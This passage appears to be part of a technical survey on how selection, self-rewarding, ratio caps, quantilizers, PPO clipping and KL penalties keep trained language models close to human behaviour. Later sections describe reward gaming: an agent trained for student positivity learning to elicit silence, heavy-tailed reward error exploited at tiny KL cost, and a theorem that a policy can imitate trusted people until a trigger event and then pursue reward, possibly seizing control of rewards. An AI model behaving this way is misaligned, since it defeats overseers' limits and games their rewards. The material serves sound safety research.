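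Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. At the settings of this experiment, their condition would allow less than one part in ten billion of synthetic data, though the loop was stable with 10 percent. They also compute which reference data to collect to keep rare categories above a minimum share. Their mix kept four protected categories above 8 percent with 67 percent synthetic data, while evenly balanced real data failed to do so with 50 percent. The method preserves rare content by training on a mix that deliberately differs from the real one to offset the users' choices.

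### What a verifier adds

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies retraining with a verifier in linear regression. A model estimates unknown coefficients and uses its estimates to generate labels with random noise. The verifier has its own estimate, which may be wrong, and rejects labels too far from what that estimate predicts. The developer refits the model on the labels that pass.

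Suppose a regression model estimates a single coefficient as 1, while the verifier estimates it as 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts labels between −1 and 1. The average accepted label is 0.28, which becomes the model's next estimate, and the estimate after that is 0.08. The estimate keeps moving toward 0 even though the acceptance range is fixed, because a regression model can't represent a distribution with its ends cut off. Each refit restores the full bell-shaped noise, and the verifier cuts off the ends again. A language model also fits its filtered data only approximately, so some of this drift probably occurs there too.

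Yi and colleagues prove that the model's estimate converges to the verifier's, provided the number of accepted samples grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to. Early rounds can still bring the model closer to the truth, because filtering removes random error from the first estimate. Suppose the first estimate has an average squared error of 1, the verifier is off by 0.5, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier. The error falls to 0.20 after seven rounds and then rises to 0.25, the verifier's own squared error. If the verifier were off by 1.5, the first two rounds would help, but the error would end at 2.25.

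In this setting, accuracy and closeness to the source of the real data are the same thing, because one set of true coefficients determines both. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single true model for natural language.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs, keeping only the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best result was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 available images. But the strongest verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator indirectly received information from them. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

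In a second experiment, a small language model summarised news articles, and the researchers kept for training the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model's scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Because the model wrote only one summary per article, using greedy decoding (which gives roughly the most probable summary), the researchers were mostly selecting which articles to train on and could not choose between summaries of the same article.

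*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the filter with a corrector that moves outputs towards the best available model of the real data. If the corrected data are half model output and half output from that best model, the bound on how much of an old error survives each round is half as large as it would be without correction. The guarantee concerns closeness to real data, but building the ideal corrector would require already knowing the distribution that training is meant to find. In practice, the paper uses a physics simulator to correct generated human movements, which kept the generator from collapsing. A simulator can be used to check whether a movement is possible, but not how often people make it.

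Other theory deals only with accuracy. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyse linear classifiers trained on examples that an imperfect judge has selected. Keeping the easy examples gives the lowest error when the judge is excellent and the source of the labels is poor, while keeping the hard ones gives the lowest error when both are excellent. They show that selection can prevent collapse, meaning growing test error, but make no claim about how often the classifier's answers match human habits.

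### Models that grade themselves

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve by judging its own outputs, even though it gains no new information, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A program can quickly compute the model's probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable whole answer can be intractable. They call training a model towards answers it rates highly "sharpening", and mostly study the case where the rating is the logarithm of the model's own probability.

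With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy for this reward raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. At β = 1, that squares the probabilities. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, one round of exact optimization changes them to about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0001. As β approaches zero, only the most probable answer remains. If people give that answer with probability q, the total variation distance from people becomes 1 − q. On a question with many reasonable answers, q may be very small, which would put the distance close to its maximum of 1.

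Huang and colleagues show that sampling many answers and training on the most probable one sharpens a model if the base model gives enough probability to its best answer. This condition, called coverage, can be hard to meet for long answers. If the most probable token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so a few dozen samples will almost certainly miss it. Huang and colleagues also prove that a reinforcement-learning version with deliberate exploration can avoid the need for coverage.

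A separate assumption is that the most probable answer is also correct. The experiments support this for some tasks. One small model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions to mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones, and choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many rounds, with the latest model supplying the reward each time. Under exact optimisation with β = 1, every round squares the probabilities again. Two answers that start at 51 and 49 percent are at 78 and 22 percent after five rounds, and the more likely one reaches 99.4 percent after seven.

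Their main theorem limits the share of queries on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

[1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)] / (γδ√n)

where T is the number of rounds and n the number of samples per round. The smallest probability that any round's model gives its top answer on any query is c, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the best and second-best answers. The quality of the initial model enters through κ₀, the average of one divided by its top answer's probability. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the best solution to each round's training problem.

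Under the definitions that Fu, Wang and colleagues use, more rounds can at most halve the limit. Since c covers the initial model too, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the term with κ₀, which shrinks exponentially, is never larger than the permanent one. An initial model with little confidence in its top answers also makes c small, and later rounds can't raise it. Fu, Wang and colleagues emphasise the exponential shrinkage and conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, but their definitions support a much weaker conclusion.

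The theorem is also only about confidence, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it. It implies accuracy only if we also assume that the model's most probable answers are right, and it doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to human behaviour.

### Human answers as the winners

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) selects answers by who wrote them instead of how good they are. As *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes it, the developer starts with queries and human answers. In each round, the previous model answers each query, and the developer trains a new model to prefer the human answer to the previous model's. The training uses the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization*, with the previous model as the reference.

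Suppose people give answer A with probability h and the model gives it with probability p. At the start of a round, the average update to the log-odds of A is proportional to h − p. If people give A 90 percent of the time and the model gives it 70 percent of the time, the model becomes more likely to give A. If h and p are equal, the average update is zero because the human and model answers are statistically identical. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced SPIN, states that the process converges only when the model's distribution equals that of the human data.

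That is a statement about closeness to people, but it describes where training can rest and doesn't ensure that training gets there. If each round optimises the loss exactly over all possible policies, the new model's probabilities are proportional to

old probability × (human probability / old probability)^(1/β)

At β = 1, one round reaches the human distribution. At β = 0.1, one round would take the model in the example from 0.70 past 0.90 to above 0.999999. Stopping each round early can limit the overshoot.

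The human data also have to represent the human policy. If a dataset has only one human answer per query, a flexible model can match it perfectly by giving that answer every time. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human answers has the same ideal solution, as *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out, though reaching it typically takes a very large number of good examples. Since SPIN has the same target, its possible advantage is that it gets more out of limited human data. The paper that introduced SPIN acknowledges that a fixed human target limits how well the model can perform.

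### Better answers or human answers?

Only some of these guarantees concern closeness to people, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

| Result | What the selector must get right | What the starting model or data must cover | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues, chosen outputs only | Choices follow a fixed reward | Highest-reward outputs | Reward |
| Ferbach and colleagues, with reference data | Nothing, if the chosen share is below 1/K | The model starts at the reference distribution | Closeness to the reference data |
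| Yi and colleagues | The verifier's estimate must be near the truth | Real data informative about every coefficient | Accuracy, which in regression is also closeness to the data's source |
| Gillman and colleagues | The corrector must know the best fit | A start near the best fit | Closeness to real data |
| Huang and colleagues | Probable answers must be good ones | Enough probability on the top answer | The base model's top answer |
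| Fu, Wang and colleagues | Probable answers must be good ones | Minimum confidence and a clear leader in every round | Confidence in the model's own top answer |
| SPIN | Which answers people wrote | Enough human answers, and a model able to match them | Closeness to the human data |

Yi and colleagues present verification as a way to escape model collapse, while Ferbach and colleagues warn that training on chosen outputs collapses diversity. Both can be right about the same loop because they define collapse differently. Yi and colleagues count a loop as collapsed if its error ends up higher than the first model's. A loop that ends by giving one excellent answer to each question passes that test even though it has lost nearly all its variety.

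Some of the added distance from people is the improvement the developer wanted. If people answer a question correctly a quarter of the time, a model that is always right must be at a total variation distance of at least 0.75 from them. Selecting outputs with a consistent answer key keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another, and it produces that minimum distance if the base model matches people. Selecting by ranking also reduces the variety among the correct answers.

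Selection can also change properties of the outputs that the reward was not meant to measure. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label for an image, whatever that label was. Over ten rounds, the ten categories became less equal in frequency, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training data were real, the categories stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

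Having people select the outputs doesn't remove the problem, since people often prefer to read things they wouldn't write. If most people answer a stranger's question curtly but choose the warmest of four replies, training on their choices makes the model warmer than they are. The people who choose may also differ from those whose writing trained the base model. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to the documentation of one dataset of rated images, its raters were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies.

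## How much does a bound on every step's probability ratio guarantee?

Picking the best of four answers makes any whole answer at most four times as likely as before. Training methods are more often designed to limit the change at each token, since a language model produces text one token at a time. Token probabilities multiply, so a limit that looks strict for one token can allow a large change over a long answer.

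### From one step to a whole run

Let h(y|x) be the probability that people take action y in context x, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the model does. An action can be a token, a command or a whole message. Suppose the ratio π(y|x)/h(y|x) is at most a for every action in every context. Then any event over T steps is at most aᵀ times as likely when the model acts as when people act.

To prove this, take one complete run. Let e be the probability that the environment (a user, a website, a piece of software) produces the next context, given everything so far. The run's probability is

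with the model: e(x₁) π(y₁|x₁) e(x₂|x₁, y₁) π(y₂|x₂) …

with people: e(x₁) h(y₁|x₁) e(x₂|x₁, y₁) h(y₂|x₂) …

Dividing the first line by the second cancels every e and leaves T per-step ratios, whose product is at most aᵀ. An event is a set of complete runs. Since each run in the set is at most aᵀ times as likely with the model, the event is too.

The developer doesn't have to list the bad events in advance or know how the environment works. But the environment must respond to the model as it would to a person. If users answer a machine differently, the e factors no longer cancel, and the ratios between them enter the product. The limit must also hold in every context, including those that people rarely reach.

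T counts the steps in one run. If a model answers a million unrelated queries with 1,000 tokens each, the expected number of harmful answers grows by a factor of at most a^1000, because each query is a separate run. If each query depends on earlier answers, the whole conversation is one run.

| Steps | Total factor at 1.01 per step | Total factor at 1.001 per step | Largest per-step ratio for a total factor of 10 |
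|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 2.7 | 1.0023 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴³ | 22,000 | 1.00023 |
| 100,000 | 10⁴³² | 10⁴³ | 1.000023 |

With a ratio bound of 1.01 per token and answers of 1,000 tokens, something people do in one answer in a million could appear in up to 2.1 percent of the model's answers. If people do it in one answer in 10,000, the bound on the model's rate exceeds 100 percent and gives no information. To keep the total factor within a fixed limit, the permitted excess over 1 per token has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of tokens.

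If each of G training rounds limits the ratio relative to the previous round's model, the total factor is a to the power GT, the same as for a single run G times as long. With a = 1.001 and T = 1,000 tokens, the factor is 2.7 after one round and about 22,000 after ten. If every round instead limits the ratio relative to the same fixed policy, the factor stays at 2.7 however many rounds there are. This doesn't include any error in that policy as an estimate of human behaviour.

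### A robot with a certified limit

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) applies this bound to robot control. It takes a fairly safe base policy, which plays the role of the human policy, and adapts it to finish a task faster. If the base policy breaks a safety rule with probability at most ε, the adapted policy does so with probability at most εαᵀ, where α is the cap on the per-step ratio and T is the number of steps.

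They estimate ε by running the base policy many times. If N independent runs contain no violations, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, and a similar formula covers runs with some violations. With a one-in-ten-million chance of error, 10,000 runs without a violation would give ε = 0.0016. Their base policy had some violations in around 10,000 runs, which gave ε = 0.009.

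A program enforces the cap by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, which replaces the adapted policy's distribution over actions with the nearest one, in KL divergence, whose ratio to the base policy never exceeds α. Both policies draw continuous actions from bell curves, so the replacement curve has to be narrower than the base policy's. Otherwise the ratio could grow without limit for extreme actions.

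Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. The theoretical limit on the failure rate rose from 0.009 at α = 1 to 1 at about α = 1.25. Over the same range, limits estimated from 1,000 test runs stayed near 0.025. They exceeded 0.009 even at α = 1, presumably because a failure rate estimated from 1,000 runs is less precise than one estimated from 10,000.

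The guarantee allowed only a small improvement. At α = 1.12, where the theoretical limit was 0.1, successful runs took 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0. At α = 100, where the theory gives no guarantee, the estimated limit stayed near 0.025 and runs took about 12.0 steps when the researchers trained the robot with the cap in place. When they trained it without regard to the hazard and applied the cap only afterwards, at the same α, its average path crossed the hazard.

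The researchers kept T small in two ways. The base policy had trained with a limit of 100 steps but usually finished in about 14, so they lowered the limit to 21. At a base failure rate of 0.009, this raises the α at which the bound becomes useless from about 1.05 to 1.25. A shorter limit can also cause more failures, because a robot that arrives late counts as a failure, so they chose the length that allowed the largest α. They also made the robot choose a new action only a tenth as often.

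A language model can't skip choices in this way, because it must choose every token. A developer could count each sentence as one step, but a sentence's ratio is the product of its token ratios, so a cap of 1.01 per sentence is much stricter than the same cap per token.

### When the bound is exact and when it is loose

Cloete and colleagues explain that the bound is so conservative because the proof treats every option as if it had become α times as likely, although probabilities still have to add up to 1. They conclude that the bound is tight only in the trivial case of α = 1, but this claim is too strong for the probability of a single event.

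Suppose a harmful course of action takes 1,000 steps, and people have a 1.4 percent chance of stopping at each one. They complete it about 7.5 times in 10 million. A model whose probability ratio is capped at 1.01 per step can raise the probability of continuing from 0.986 to 0.99586. It then completes the course 1.6 percent of the time, which is exactly 1.01^1000 times the human rate. The bound is therefore exact when safety depends on people having many small chances to change their minds. With a cap of 1.015, the model could continue with certainty at each step and always complete the course.

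Most events don't combine the largest possible increase at every step. If people choose between two equally likely words at each of 1,000 positions in a text, and a model chooses the first word with probability 0.505, the ratio at each position is 1.01 for the first word and 0.99 for the second. People use the first word at least 550 times in about 0.09 percent of texts, and the model does so in about 0.24 percent, nearly three times as often. The ratio reaches the bound of 21,000 only for the text that uses the first word at every position, which neither people nor the model would write in practice. Over the whole text, the KL divergence from the model to people is 0.05 nats.

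The bound is also smaller if the early tokens determine whether the event happens. If the first 50 tokens determine whether an answer is harmful, the factor is at most 1.01^50, or about 1.64, because the model's probabilities for everything that can follow add up to 1.

Predictable text lowers the factor too, since no probability can rise above 1. A token that people choose with probability 0.9999 can become at most 1.0001 times as likely. If 800 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are at least this predictable and the ratio for each of the other 200 is capped at 1.01, the total factor is at most 7.9.

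How close a trained model comes to the bound probably depends on what changed its probabilities. If the errors at different steps are unrelated, some ratios are above 1 and others below it, so they partly cancel over a run. But a reward that favours an outcome makes the actions leading to it more likely at every step, as in the example of the model that stops less often than people do.

### Which probability goes on top

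The proof limits the model's probability divided by the human probability. Limiting the inverse ratio instead gives a much weaker safety guarantee. Suppose that in a single decision, people choose a harmful option one time in a million. If the model's probability is at most 1.01 times the human one, the model chooses that option at most 1.01 times in a million. If instead the human probability is at most 1.01 times the model's, the model gives the harmless options a total probability of at least 0.999999/1.01, or about 0.9901. The harmful option can have the remaining 0.99 percent, so the model can choose it about 9,900 times as often as people do.

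Ordinary training on human text penalises a model for missing what people wrote, but barely penalises it for adding what they wouldn't. Suppose a model is accurate except that, at every step, it gives 1 percent of its probability to tokens people would never use there. It still gives each human token 99 percent of the right probability, so its loss on human text rises by only about 0.01 nats per token. But in a 1,000-token answer, it will almost certainly write at least one token that people would never use there.

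Limiting the ratio in the direction that safety requires is harder, because the developer needs to know how likely people would be to write what the model wrote, and has only samples of human text. A sentence missing from those samples may be one that people write rarely or one that they never write. Cloete and colleagues avoid this problem because their base policy is a program whose probabilities they can compute. A limit on the inverse ratio is still useful to a developer who wants to preserve rare human opinions, because it prevents the model from dropping them.

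### A cap on the whole answer

A developer can also cap the ratio for a complete answer or plan. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as an agent that ranks its possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share of some base distribution. That distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

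A quantilizer that chooses from the top share q of human actions takes each of them 1/q times as often as people do and never takes the others. Its average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the average harm of acting as people do, for any measure of harm that is never negative. The limit is 10 times for the top 10 percent and 100 times for the top 1 percent. It holds even if nobody specifies the measure of harm, which is useful if the designers left something out of the utility function. According to MIRI, quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

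*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy with the highest estimated reward when no action may become more than c times as likely as under the old policy. In most cases, this policy multiplies the old probability of every action above a reward threshold by c and gives all other actions zero probability. Since the new probabilities must sum to 1, the actions above the threshold must have had a total probability of 1/c under the old policy, so the new policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/c.

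A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N answers from the base distribution, ranking them, and choosing at random among the top qN. The cap of 1/q on each answer's probability ratio holds exactly, even for small N. An answer with base probability p appears in the sample Np times on average, and each copy is chosen with probability at most 1/(qN), so the answer's final probability is at most p/q. Choosing the top-ranked answer is the case where q = 1/N.

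For answers of 1,000 tokens, a whole-answer cap of 10 and a per-token cap of 1.0023 give the same guarantee, but the whole-answer cap leaves the model much more freedom. If people begin an answer with "yes" 10 percent of the time, a model under the whole-answer cap can always begin with "yes" and then continue as people would, while a model under the per-token cap can begin with "yes" at most 10.02 percent of the time. Every model that satisfies the per-token cap also satisfies the whole-answer cap, so the per-token cap reduces performance without improving the overall limit. But a program can enforce the per-token cap while the model is writing.

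The guarantee weakens if an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Ten decisions, each from the top 10 percent, can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a policy for many steps at once, in tasks where each action affects the next situation. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function. To cap the probability ratio over a whole conversation or software task, the agent has to predict how the environment will respond, which it doesn't need to do for a single answer.

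These caps also depend on how often people make harmful mistakes. The forum post *when to use quantilization* assumes that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If people make a harmful mistake in 5 percent of cases and the reward function ignores it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make that mistake half of the time.

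### What clipping limits

The clipping rule in GRPO, which comes from an older method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also concerns a probability ratio, the new model's probability of a sampled token divided by its probability under the model that generated the training data. With a common setting of 0.2, clipping is meant to keep this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The model in the denominator is a recent version of the one being trained, so the ratio doesn't measure distance from human behaviour. Even if clipping kept every token's ratio within that range, the probability of a 100-token output could still grow by a factor of about 83 million.

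In practice, clipping doesn't keep the ratio within its range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its control tasks, although the intended maximum was 1.2. Once a sample's ratio passes the limit, that sample no longer pushes it further out, but other samples may, because they share the same parameters. Momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, can do so too. The condition under which the ratio moves further out held for 25 to 45 percent of a million samples, depending on the task.

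Wang and colleagues also prove that keeping the sampled action's ratio within the range doesn't limit the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and an update changes them to 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. If the first token is sampled, its ratio is 1, even though the third token has become 49 times as likely. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which discusses language-model training, repeats the finding that PPO can't enforce its range. It attributes PPO's success to other causes, including a strong enough training signal and additional stabilising techniques.

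Some researchers consider clipping too strict for rare tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. PPO clips this update because the ratio is 100, though very little probability has moved. PPO allows a common token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is about 0.81. They propose limiting an estimate of the total variation distance or KL divergence instead, and report more stable and efficient training than with GRPO. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but makes the permitted range depend on the token's probability.

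These changes make sense for improving a model's score, but preventing rare harms requires a different standard. If the rare token begins a harmful action, a safety limit should catch a hundredfold rise in its probability. In the second example, the other tokens' total probability rises from 1 to 20 percent, so on average they become 20 times as likely. A check on the sampled token misses this because that token's probability fell.

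Very tight ratio limits may also be hard to enforce numerically. Developers often use one program to generate text and another to train the model. Qi and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model with identical parameters in both programs and compared the token probabilities. The ratios varied widely for rare tokens, while the total variation distance was much more stable. A cap of 1.0023 is of little use for a token if the two programs' probabilities for it differ by a larger factor.

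Ao and colleagues build their training method on a ratio limit that applies to every action, not only the sampled one. If the ratio must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the best policy usually multiplies the probability of actions with above-median reward by 1 + ε and the others by 1 − ε. Each group has half of the old probability, so the new probabilities still add up to 1. Their method trains the model towards these ratios and pushes a ratio back if it overshoots, whereas PPO only stops pushing it further.

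The method's probability ratios were more stable than PPO's in several simulated control tasks. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics language model, the method kept its gains at larger clipping ranges and over more training epochs, while GRPO became unstable. But the method penalises large ratios without preventing them, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. The limit is also relative to the latest model, so the permitted changes can compound across updates.

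### Changing the ratio while generating text

The sampling method also changes how likely a finished model is to produce a given answer. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, drops the rest, and rescales. Each remaining token becomes at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely as before. Over 100 tokens, this can make a particular answer up to about 38,000 times as likely.

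Top-p sampling can nevertheless make a model safer. If a model gives 1 percent of its probability to tokens that people would never use, top-p sampling will usually remove them. It also removes rare tokens that people do use, because it ranks tokens only by the model's probabilities.

Greedy decoding raises the most probable token's probability from p to 1, a factor of 1/p. If the model is nearly certain, the factor is close to 1. If the leading token has a probability of only 0.2, the factor is 5, and 100 such choices make the full sequence about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as it was under the original model.

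Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2, sampling takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 then have probabilities of about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.074, so the rarest is 7.4 times as likely as before.

These factors multiply those from training. If a developer certifies a per-token ratio of at most 1.001 under ordinary sampling and then deploys the model with top-p at 0.9, the limit rises to about 1.112 per token. Over 100 tokens, the limit on the whole sequence's ratio rises from about 1.1 to about 42,000.

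## Is staying close to a learned imitation the same as staying close to people?

Nobody can compute the human policy, so developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from a base model instead. Write b(y|x) for the base model's probability of answer y to query x. The ratio that matters for safety is then a product:

π(y|x) / h(y|x) = [π(y|x) / b(y|x)] × [b(y|x) / h(y|x)]

The penalty acts only on the first factor, which is how many times as often the trained model gives an answer as the base model does. If the penalty keeps that factor below 10 but the base model gives an answer 10,000 times as often as people do, the trained model can still give it almost 100,000 times as often as people do.

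Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained model's answers gives the same split for KL divergence:

KL(model to human) = KL(model to base) + average of ln(b/h) over the model's answers

The last term depends on the base model's errors on the answers that the trained model gives. Ordinary training mostly corrects its errors on the answers that people give, so a reward can lead the trained model to the answers where the base model is most wrong.

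Suppose people give some answer once in 10 million queries and the base model gives it once in 1,000. The divergence from people to the base model is only 0.001 nats, so the base model looks almost perfect. A reward then favours the answer, and the trained model gives it half the time. The trained model's divergence is 2.8 nats from the base model but 7.4 nats from people.

A policy that makes an event certain, and otherwise acts like the base model, has a divergence of ln(1/p) from that model, where p is the event's probability under the base model. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can make any event certain if its probability under the base model is at least 1 in 22,000. With 20 nats, the probability can be as low as 1 in 485 million.

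### What a careful imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an ideal imitator. They consider an agent with one long history of actions and observations, in which trusted people took the first actions. A Bayesian imitator predicts what those people would do next. It treats every computer program that makes such predictions as a possible explanation of their behaviour. A program of L bits starts with weight 2 to the power −L. The imitator raises the weights of programs that predict well and averages all the predictions by weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can run it exactly.

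A second policy tries to maximise a utility function, such as total reward, while staying within a KL limit from the imitator. Let E be an event that happens for the first time in the agent's history. The theorem states that for any target below the highest achievable utility, some policy exceeds the target from then on, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d

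K(U) and K(E) are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs that describe the utility function and the event. K(v) is the length for the target multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. (The paper's statement divides by ln 2, which is looser than its proof allows.)

The proof pairs every program with a modified copy that acts like the original until E happens and then pursues the utility function. The change adds at most Δ bits, so the copy starts with at least 2 to the power −Δ of the original's weight. Because E has never happened, the two have predicted every human action equally well, and their relative weights haven't changed. When E happens, the copies together therefore hold at least that share of the total weight. The imitator must then give any sequence of the optimiser's actions at least 2 to the power −Δ times the probability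 that the optimiser gives it, which limits the logarithm of the ratio of the optimiser's probability to the imitator's to at most Δ bits.

For example, if Δ is 30 bits, the twins hold about a billionth of the weight, and switching to the optimiser uses at most 20.8 nats of the divergence budget, however long it then acts. If the trusted people would never act that way, the divergence from them is infinite. The optimiser can also save the whole budget by imitating the base policy until E happens, provided that waiting doesn't lose it too much utility.

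If a program can describe the human policy, the imitator's list of hypotheses includes that program. This failure happens because the imitator can't yet distinguish that program from its twin.

The strength of the constraint depends on Δ, which the theorem doesn't quantify. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Yet even 100 bytes of instructions are 800 bits, or 555 nats, far above a limit of 10 or 20 nats. But spread over a million tokens, 555 nats is less than 0.001 nats per token. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an agent that runs for a long time under a loose total limit than for a short answer under a tight one.

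The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, and a training method might not find it. Whether the policy is harmful depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that could get nearly the maximum reward only by taking control of how people assign rewards.

### Why more human data doesn't remove the problem

The number of human actions doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps the imitator choose between programs whose predictions have differed, but a program and its twin make the same predictions until the twin's trigger occurs, so data can't rule out the twin before then.

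More data uses up some possible triggers, but the simplest one left becomes more complicated only very slowly. For example, growing a dataset from a million actions to a trillion uses up the billionth action as a trigger, but leaves action number 10 to the power 15, which takes hardly any more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

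This result is compatible with the theorem of Foster and colleagues, in which the imitator's error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The theorem assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the demonstrations. More human data makes an imitator better in familiar situations, but an optimiser can search for unfamiliar ones.

A limit on total variation distance would not solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues prove that the highest-utility policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the utility function, even if the base policy perfectly copies trusted people.

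### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether a real language model leaves similar room, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, played the student and served as the base policy for the teacher. A separate program scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

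The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. They instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. Four runs had a budget of 10 nats and three had 20. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

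The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a conversation of empty replies earns a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty replies. After that, further empty replies were likely under the base model, so continuing them used little of the budget. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly establish the pattern.

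When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the same budgets, the average divergence per token halved. Yet empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A developer who looked only at divergence per token would have wrongly concluded that the agents had moved closer to the base model.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of cases and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent.

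Cohen and colleagues infer that the agents were further from people than from the base model, because they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured the human rate. The small penalty for continued silence may not even reflect an error by the base model, since a person asked to continue a transcript full of empty replies might well add another.

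The experiment also tested only part of the theory. As the researchers acknowledge, silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple. It does show that, within a fairly tight KL limit, training with a reward can make a simple behaviour the agent's usual one even when the base model rarely starts it.

### When the reward is occasionally very wrong

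A KL penalty could still fail with a perfect base model, which would make the second factor in the product equal to 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is what the developer wants and X is the reward's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value increases.

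They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The policy slightly raises the total probability of answers with rewards above some threshold t and otherwise leaves the base model alone. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises that probability to 10/t. Those answers then contribute more than 10 to the average reward, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows.

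| Threshold t | Base model's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | Gain in average reward | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | about 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | about 15 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the chance of exceeding t were instead e to the power −t, which is not heavy-tailed, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold.

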